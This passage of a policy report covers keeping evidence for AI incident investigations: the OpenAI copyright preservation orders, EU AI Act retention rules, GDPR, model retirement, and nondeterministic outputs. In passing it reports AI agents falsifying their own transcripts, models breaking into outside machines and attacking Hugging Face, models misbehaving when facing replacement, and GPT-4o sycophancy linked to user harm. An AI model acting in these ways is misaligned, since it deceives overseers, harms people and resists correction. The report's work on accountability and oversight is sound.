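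The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products, and other news publishers brought similar cases. One question is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and its past conversations are the best evidence. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of those conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the conversations that users wanted to delete, or make them anonymous. OpenAI was reluctant to keep everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

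The publishers presented figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May Wang issued a two-page *Order* (Wang, 2025) directing the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Such an order is a legal hold, a duty to stop deleting records because a court case or inquiry may need them. Wang's order covered only future deletions, so it couldn't restore anything OpenAI had deleted in the nearly four months since the January hearing.

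OpenAI's chief operating officer explained the order's scope in a post for users (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, the interface through which other companies' software runs OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to organisations. It also did not affect API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs.

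OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, and Lightcap objected that the order "fundamentally conflicts" with what the company had promised its users. OpenAI stored the conversations separately, and only a small legal and security team could open them, solely to meet legal obligations. This was a sensible way to protect users, but it would also have kept an engineer from using the conversations to explain a fault in ChatGPT.

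OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving conversations would make infringement look rarer than it was. People who investigate AI incidents may have the same problem. For example, users may be especially likely to delete conversations about their health or relationships, where bad advice can do a lot of harm.

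The general duty lasted four and a half months. OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded the terms on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving conversations from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the users were. Most of these domains appear to belong to small news sites.

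### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of ChatGPT's stored conversations. They first asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later refused to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations that involved the publishers. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

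Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein thought Wang had given enough weight to users' privacy. The sample was limited, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order already restricted how the parties could use the evidence.

By then OpenAI had delivered a first version, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

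In July 2026 the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company has deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and almost all its API logs since the Times sued, and that it continued deleting after Wang's order. They also say it had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample because it had not kept the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

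OpenAI rejects this account. In its reply, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI calls the publishers' motion an "end run around proving their case". It says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history.

The quality of the sample matters because OpenAI is relying on it. In October the company told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000, is a fair estimate for the conversations the sample represents if the missing ones were much like the rest, but it is too low, by an amount nobody can measure, if people who copied articles were more likely to delete their chats.

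The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample at all, but the court had apparently not ruled on this by early December. Stein also had to decide whether to settle the main copyright questions without a trial, as the parties had requested in September (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The case also shows that a company can keep records in a form that is very hard to use. OpenAI stores its logs in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The publishers say that since the Times sued, OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of conversations, making them unsearchable. Vincent Monaco, who testified for OpenAI, estimated that after the company had retrieved and decompressed 20 million conversations, removing identifying details from them would take another three to four weeks. The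 publishers dispute how hard this was, because they later learned that OpenAI already had a set of 78 million conversations without identifying details.

### What the EU AI Act will require

A court can order a company to preserve records only once there is a dispute, and by then the company may have deleted them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets retention periods in advance for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help manage migration. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

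Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. But the article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

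For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. One recruitment tool might store the model's full input text and all of its output, while another might store only a candidate number, a score and a time. The second log might satisfy Article 12, but an investigator could not use it to find out why a candidate got a low score.

Article 12 does not mention tampering either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into checks an assessor could carry out. One check, taken from an auditing manual, is whether the system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs. This would be a useful addition because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

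Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep whichever of these logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change this. Many companies will probably keep logs for only six months, because longer storage costs money and creates legal risks. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic, which took about seven months to find its oldest break-in.

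Under Article 18, the provider must keep its documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This includes a technical description of the system, records of how the provider manages quality, and the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The technical description covers the design, the training data, the tests and their results, and later changes, as well as part of the training history and some information about the surrounding software. The provider doesn't have to keep the weights, the training data itself or a working copy of the system.

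The ten years start when the system goes on the market, not when people stop using it. An unchanged system that went on the market in 2028 could still be in use in 2039, after the duty to keep its records had ended.

Article 18 also applies when a provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up. Each member state must decide how the documents will then stay available to its authorities. The Act does not create an archive or specify who would pay for one. The rule covers only the documentation, so a liquidator could comply with it and still lose the logs and the model.

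Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it can then make the change. The paragraph has no rule about logs that an automatic process is about to delete. A careful company would pause that process and copy the affected system before working on it. For a firm that runs someone else's model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend copying the logs and any document store that the model draws on, and freezing the versions of its settings.

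None of this binds companies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The oldest systems, whose builders are the most likely to have left, may therefore never have to meet these requirements.

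Many high-risk systems will also depend on a model that another company trained. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a recruitment tool built on such a model, drawing on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff. The tool's provider is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the company that trained the model. Even if the provider keeps its documentation for the full ten years, those records could contain very little about how the model learned to behave as it does.

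### Rules for the developers of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its transparency chapter agree to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, so the description that was accurate at the time of an incident should survive later updates.

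The code goes further for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date they document it, whichever is later. That information should include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, and the inputs and failures that contributed to the model's output. Of the rules described here, this is the closest to a duty to preserve evidence of causes, but it still depends on the developer noticing the incident and gathering the right material before its ordinary logs expire.

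American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no general retention period for transcripts, logs or weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have been much more useful to an investigator than the amended version. It would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with provisions modelled on California's, including the five-year rule for redacted information.

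### Reporting an incident and keeping the evidence

All these laws and the code also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several of these deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, 2 after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Logs for at least six months, documentation for ten years |
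| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Information gathered about a serious incident for at least five years, model documentation for ten |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | 72 hours | Unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years |

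A company can meet every reporting deadline and still lose the evidence, because the deadline generally runs from when the company learns of the incident, while a log's retention period runs from when the log is created. If the company discovers the incident late, it may have already deleted the records of an event it must report within days. A report written that quickly is also likely to contain mistakes, and no one can correct them without the underlying records.

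Companies do not have to report every incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, so near misses fall outside the definition. California's definition is broader in one respect. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When an event does not qualify, no authority receives a report that might lead it to ask for the logs.

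Some incidents also escape the company's own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them. A person may take weeks to notice a problem and longer to complain, and some logs will expire in the meantime.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need technical records and organisational ones, such as records of who approved a change, which risks the company had accepted and how staff passed on warnings. The documentation that companies must keep for ten years under the AI Act should contain some of this, but much of it may be in emails and chat messages, which the Act's rules on logs do not cover.

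### Data protection law and the duty to delete

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from keeping personal data indefinitely. Under its principle of storage limitation, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. The regulation doesn't set a fixed period, so the company has to choose one and justify it. A possible future need is a weak justification for keeping millions of private conversations.

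People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company must do so without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data, or if it relied on the person's consent and they have withdrawn it. One exception applies when EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. This should cover the AI Act's six-month retention requirement once it takes effect. An American court order doesn't qualify for that exception, but another covers data needed for a legal claim.

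OpenAI was therefore in a difficult position with its European users in 2025. In his post, Lightcap asked whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer directly. He wrote that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law, but that the Times' demand did not meet the company's privacy standards. The October agreement eased the conflict by releasing OpenAI from keeping the European conversations, so an investigator today will probably not find a conversation that a German user deleted in June 2025.

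The GDPR can sometimes help to preserve evidence. When a company no longer needs someone's data, Article 18 lets that person ask the company to store it instead of deleting it if they need it for a legal claim. A person harmed by a chatbot could use this right to save the record of their conversations, but they would have to realise that the chatbot had harmed them and make the request before the retention period ended.

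Even from a safety perspective, companies have good reasons to delete most conversations. Hackers cannot steal records that a company has not kept, and users may be more willing to discuss a serious problem if they know the record will be deleted. Nearly all conversations will never matter to an investigation, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

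Some businesses want their provider to keep no records, perhaps because they handle medical files or legal advice. OpenAI offers zero-data-retention agreements for this purpose. Under such an agreement, a legal hold cannot help an investigator because there are no records to preserve, and the provider has no transcripts to search if it later discovers a fault in the model.

The customer can keep its own logs instead. This may be the best arrangement for privacy, because the data stays with the organisation that already has a reason to hold it. But the customer must set up those logs before the incident. It may not receive the model's full chain of thought, in which case neither company has a copy. And a fault that slightly affects each of a thousand customers may be visible only to someone who can compare their logs.

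### Partial remedies

Companies can reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation by replacing names with pseudonyms. Under the GDPR's definition, the information that links each pseudonym to a person must be stored separately and securely. An investigator can then follow one user's conversations over several weeks without knowing who the user is. If that user complains, the company can use the link to find the right transcript, which it could not do if the data were fully anonymous.

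The GDPR's limits still apply to pseudonymised records, because the data is personal as long as somebody can reconnect it to a person. People reveal a lot about themselves in conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in such data. A company can remove more of the text, but this can destroy its value as evidence, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show.

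Restricted access protects privacy without changing the text. A company could set up a sealed store like OpenAI's but add a rule that lets approved investigators open it after a serious incident. The company would need to define "serious incident" clearly and log who looked at which records. Users would also have to trust the company not to widen the rule later, and some would not.

Targeted holds limit the amount of data instead. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could go back to deleting nearly everyone's new conversations while saving those from accounts linked to the listed domains. The publishers already had a suspicion and could name the domains, but an investigator looking into a fault that nobody has yet described has no such list.

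A better starting point is to keep the less sensitive evidence for longer. System prompts, tool settings, model version numbers and the dates of changes usually contain little or no personal data, so a company can keep them for many years without much risk to users. With these records, investigators would have been able to answer several of the questions in the Grok and Claude investigations. The records cannot show what happened in a particular conversation, but a later investigator would at least know which system to examine.

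### A worked example: the screening tool

In this invented case, an employer scores job applications with a tool that a software vendor built on another company's model. The vendor put the tool on the market in March 2028, after the AI Act's rules for recruitment took effect. On 15 January 2029, the tool gives very low scores to applicants with a gap in their employment history, and the employer rejects them. Nobody notices the problem until 20 August, 217 days later, when a lawyer for one of the applicants writes to ask why the applicant was rejected.

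The employer and the vendor both delete their logs after 180 days, so they deleted the logs from 15 January on 14 July, 37 days before anyone looked. The company that trained the model never stored the applications or the scores, under its zero-data-retention agreement with the vendor.

A 180-day setting is also slightly too short for the AI Act. Six months from 15 January ends on 15 July, so both companies deleted the logs a day early. The longest six-month period in the calendar is 184 days, so a company that keeps its logs that long will always comply. In this case, 184 days would have ended on 18 July, still more than a month too early.

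The vendor's documentation survives because the vendor must keep it until March 2038. It describes how the tool should treat gaps in employment and which bias tests the vendor ran. It may also record that the vendor changed the scoring instructions on 12 January, which would be a strong lead. It does not contain the scores or the text that reached the model, so it can't show whether the change caused the rejections or whether the tool misread the dates on the applications.

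The vendor may still have to report the case. If the scores broke EU anti-discrimination law, for instance because most of the rejected applicants were women returning from maternity leave, the case could count as a serious incident. If the vendor heard about it on 20 August, its report would be due by 4 September. The vendor would have to explain the likely link between its tool and the harm without the best evidence for or against that link.

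If the lawyer had written on 1 July, the employer would have had 13 days to stop the deletion. To do so, it would have needed someone who understood that the letter required a legal hold and knew how to switch off automatic deletion in both companies' systems.

Keeping every log for a year would also have preserved the January records until January 2030, but the employer would have had to justify holding thousands of unsuccessful applications for that long. It could more easily justify a reduced log with a pseudonym for each applicant, the score, the date, and the versions of the tool and its instructions. With two years of these entries, an investigator could see whether the scores fell just after the change of 12 January and when they recovered.

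The reduced log would not show why the scores fell. To find out, the investigator would need to score the application again, with and without the gap in employment. The applicant probably still has a copy, so this would be possible if somebody can still run the tool and the model as they were in January.

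## Whether a retired model can still be run as it was

In the screening-tool example, the investigation starts after seven months, when the model is probably still in service. After a longer delay, it might not be. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026. An inquiry as slow as the one into the Key Largo crash would start several model generations after the model was retired.

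### What Anthropic has promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that the company puts to significant internal use "moving forward". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for going further than any other AI lab, but added that it still had to find a practical way to give people access to old models.

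Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old models, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. Investigating incidents was not one of the reasons. The promise does not cover checkpoints from the middle of training, versions that hardly anyone used, or the prompts and software around a model, all of which an investigator might need.

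Anthropic's own inquiry into its models' break-ins relied on the weights of unreleased models. These included the early version of Opus 4.6 that got into an outsider's machine in January 2026 and a half-trained checkpoint of Mythos 5 that staff used to test a remedy. Anthropic still had both when it needed them, but its promise to preserve model weights probably did not require it to keep either. The commitments also do not specify who would take over the weights if the company closed.

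When Anthropic retires a model, it also writes a report on the model's deployment and interviews the model about its development and use. The report could help a later investigator because it contains the staff's analysis. The interview is much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting can bias a model's answers, and its first account of the break-ins relied too much on what Claude had said.

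Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its chat app, and to people who apply for access through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to approve applications liberally. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

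*Model deprecations* lists seven more models that Anthropic has since retired from its own API. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem named five models that had given faulty answers, and Opus 3 is the only one of them that the company still offers. An outside engineer who wanted to check the postmortem's account of Sonnet 4 would need Amazon or Google to still sell the model, which is possible because both set their own retirement dates.

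### How OpenAI and Google retire models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had improved the personality of newer models based on what people liked about GPT-4o. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after users objected.

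GPT-4o was already evidence in lawsuits when OpenAI withdrew it. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's excessive agreement contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Its AI-written summary attributes the withdrawal to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations now continue on newer models. A plaintiff can therefore reread what GPT-4o wrote, but any new question in the same conversation goes to a different model.

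Software developers kept access to some versions for longer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI planned to remove a chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from its API in mid-February 2026. Two snapshots (fixed, dated copies) remain available until 14 January 2027. They date from August and November 2024, so neither can be the sycophantic update of April 2025, which somebody investigating sycophancy would most want to run. OpenAI's published policy on retired models does not mention keeping weights.

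The policy also retires fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model. The retailer in the earlier example would lose its refund agent that day, even if it had kept its own files carefully.

An investigator using Google's Gemini API can test the wrong model without noticing. Requests for a retired Anthropic model fail with an error, but Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, eight weeks after it released 3.7 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, shows that Google began rerouting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December. Google will start rerouting requests for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, two months after that model's release. Google announces these changes, but an investigator who missed the notice could publish findings about a model that was not involved in the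 incident.

A company that resells access may also switch models. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James questioned whether the hosting company Vercel was really supplying Gemini 3 Pro, because the benchmark results looked wrong. Vercel replied that it had rerouted requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro so that customers' apps kept working.

In September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before. From that day, an outside investigator with a new account could not have run them. Google said at the time that it was not deprecating the models, but it deprecated two of them six weeks later.

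| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum notice | 60 days | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | Varies by model |
| What happens to a request for a retired model | It fails | It fails | A newer model often answers on the Gemini API; on Google Cloud it usually fails |
| Access afterwards | Opus 3 only | Dedicated capacity in some cases, by arrangement with the sales team | None offered |
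| Published promise to keep weights | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI announced the end of the two GPT-4o snapshots three months ahead instead of the usual six, and its policy page does not explain why. Google Cloud describes retired Gemini models as "permanently deactivated", which may mean that Google has erased the weights or only that customers cannot access them.

### Four states of a model

An investigator's options depend on whether the company still serves the model, offers it on request, only stores it, or has deleted it.

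| State | Example in December 2026 | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly served | Claude Opus 4.6, until at least February 2027 | Re-enact the incident, change one input at a time, and check the company's published results |
| Available on request | Claude Opus 3 through the API | Run the same tests, if the company approves |
| Stored but not runnable | The research model that OpenAI sealed after the Hugging Face break-in | Study transcripts and training records until somebody restores the model |
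| Deleted | The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, if OpenAI did not keep it | Study whatever records survive, and test related models as weak evidence |

A model can be available to some people and not to others. Anthropic's staff could query the early Opus 4.6 in September 2026, but members of the public have never been able to. When a model is available only on request, the company under investigation decides who may test it.

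An outsider using a public API sees only what the model writes, while someone with the weights can also examine its internal activity or train it further to test a theory about what caused its behavior. A stored model, once restored, can therefore support a deeper inquiry than one that outsiders can reach only through an API. Researchers may also develop better methods later, which is a good reason to store a model even if nobody needs it now.

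### Published research that nobody can rerun

Researchers had to deal with retired models before incident investigators did. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, an early model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number of affected papers at 100 or more. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for access, but only for a limited period that it did not specify.

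A newer model doesn't help these researchers, just as the successor model didn't help the retailer in the refund example. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, a different result could mean that the original paper was wrong or only that the two models differ.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018, of which 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of those 20,575 papers, and all of the closed models used in 1,348 of them. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Without that, a later reader may not know which model to ask for, even if the company has kept them all.

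*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that about 42% of mentions of AI models in biomedical publications involved a model that its provider had retired before publication or would retire within two years after it. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. The share is now higher, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one.

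Missing code and data are a bigger obstacle than model retirement. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software engineering articles. They found only five studies fit to repeat and could not fully reproduce any of them. Retired models were a problem in at least four studies, but 35 of the articles had no code or data available, so keeping the model weights would not have helped with those.

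### Why the weights alone do not restore the behaviour

A retired model's weights can reproduce its old behaviour only if they run in a system similar to the original. Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 because of changes outside the weights, so an investigator who restored only the weights from that March would find a model that worked well.

Companies also discard the parts of a system around the model on separate schedules from the model itself. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts on its servers. It planned to end this on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. A customer who did not move it may have lost the prompts while the model they were written for was still running.

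Tools change as well. Google's Antigravity agent, which can write code and manage files, used to edit a file by rewriting all of it. The version Google released in September 2026 replaces a chosen range of lines instead, and Google planned to shut down the earlier version less than three weeks later. If the agent had lost half of a customer's file in August, an investigator testing it in late October would be using a version with a different editing tool, and might wrongly conclude that the customer had made the mistake.

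Filters can hide a model's behaviour without removing it. If an investigator asks an old model for a newspaper article through OpenAI's current system, the copyright filter might cause a refusal that the original user would not have got. An investigator who runs the weights without a filter may instead see answers that never reached anyone.

The hardware may be the hardest part to restore, and some faults appear only on certain hardware. Anthropic's 2025 ranking fault, for example, appeared only on Google's TPUs. A company can store the code and a list of settings cheaply, but few will keep obsolete chips working in case of an inquiry.

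### Different answers to the same prompt

Even on the original system, a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave an open-weight model (one anyone can download) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so the model should always have chosen the most probable next token and written the same answer.

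The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

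A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums, which can slightly change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can decide which one the model outputs. The answer one user gets therefore depends partly on how busy the server is, and hardly any transcripts record that.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that each used the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the researchers improved one of the operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models,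 have since built on this work. Even with the fix, a different chip or software version can change the answer.

So a restored model's answer differing from the one in the transcript doesn't prove that somebody restored the wrong model. If a company had used such a fix at the time of the incident, and had recorded the full input, the chip and the software versions, its rerun should match the transcript word for word. That would go a long way towards solving the problem that Dehghantanha and Homayoun identified, of proving which version produced a given output. But Thinking Machines Lab believes that nearly all the services people use today can give different answers to the same input.

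### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, an investigator has to run it many times, sampling tokens at random in the same way the live system did, and count the results. Repeating one run exactly doesn't help, because 1,000 identical runs contain no more information than one. Matching the live system's sampling is becoming harder for outsiders. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July, so outsiders may be unable to copy the setting that an old application used.

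If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Rate of the behaviour | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | 11,982 |

The refund agent that pays 2 late claims in every 100 belongs in the second row. The last row shows the rate at which Mythos 5 made excuses for bad behaviour during training. For low rates, dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same answer as the formula.

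Suppose an investigator re-enacts an incident 100 times and the model behaves well every time. This rules out only misbehavior rates above about 3%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an investigator would get 100 clean runs about nine times in ten, but a chatbot that received a million similar requests a day would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. A company could therefore honestly report that it had failed to reproduce a fault that was harming many people.

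The formula also assumes that the re-enactment matches the original conditions. If the investigator has the wrong system prompt, 3,000 clean runs may show only that the prompt mattered. To test whether a suspicious sentence was the trigger, the investigator would need thousands more runs without that sentence.

Repeated runs are affordable for short conversations. Gemini 4 Carbon's current standard price is $20 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot, so 2,995 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $60. If each run were a long agent task that produced a million tokens, the total would be about $60,000. Anthropic reduced the number of runs by restarting its models just before the harmful action, but this doesn't measure how often a model reaches that point, only how often it then goes ahead.

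### Cost and theft

The usual objection to keeping old models available is cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is a good argument against serving every old model forever, but an investigator needs only a private working copy for a few days or weeks.

Storing the weights is cheap by comparison. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Anthropic calls its promise to preserve weights "a small and low-cost first step".

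In the comments on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader proposed restarting old models from time to time, for the models' own sake. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently. Someone replied that a monthly run would take a negligible amount of computing power, unless the old software proved hard to reinstall. For an investigator, that possible difficulty is the best reason for regular restarts, because a company that restarts its archived models once a year will discover a missing component while somebody may still remember where it came from.

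Businesses can also avoid depending on the provider by using open-weight models. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend these for medical work that others will need to repeat, with a copy of the weights archived alongside the paper. The vendor of a screening tool could likewise keep its own runnable copy for as long as it liked. It might have to accept a less capable model, and it would have to maintain the software and machines itself.

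Theft is a more serious objection to keeping a retired model's weights. Somebody who stole the weights of a closed model could run it without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company could not get it back. Encrypting the stored copy and keeping it offline reduces the risk. A thief would also usually gain more from the company's newest model, which has to be on working servers anyway. This argument is weaker for a model unusually capable of harm, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Deleting such a model is the only certain way to prevent its theft, but that would destroy the best means of finding out why it behaved as it did.

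A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a retired model's stored file, but if the file is encrypted and the company loses the decryption key, nobody can run the model. Somebody has to know where that key is, which of several similar files is the version that customers used, and how to start it.

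## What is lost when the staff leave

The person who knows where the key is may have changed jobs by the time anyone needs it. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from firms that track careers and from news reports about individuals.

### How quickly people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) studied people whom AI companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that SignalFire's figures are the share who were still there two years later. Fortune (2026) reports a different measure from the data firm Zeki, which counts how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

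| Company | Still there after two years (investor's figure) | Hires for each departure (data firm's figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in mid-2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's report also promotes the software that produced its numbers, and its rankings depend on what it compares. SignalFire put Meta last of these four in May 2025 but named it "Best in Show" that August. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) explains that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic was still hard to assess because the companies were so small and young.

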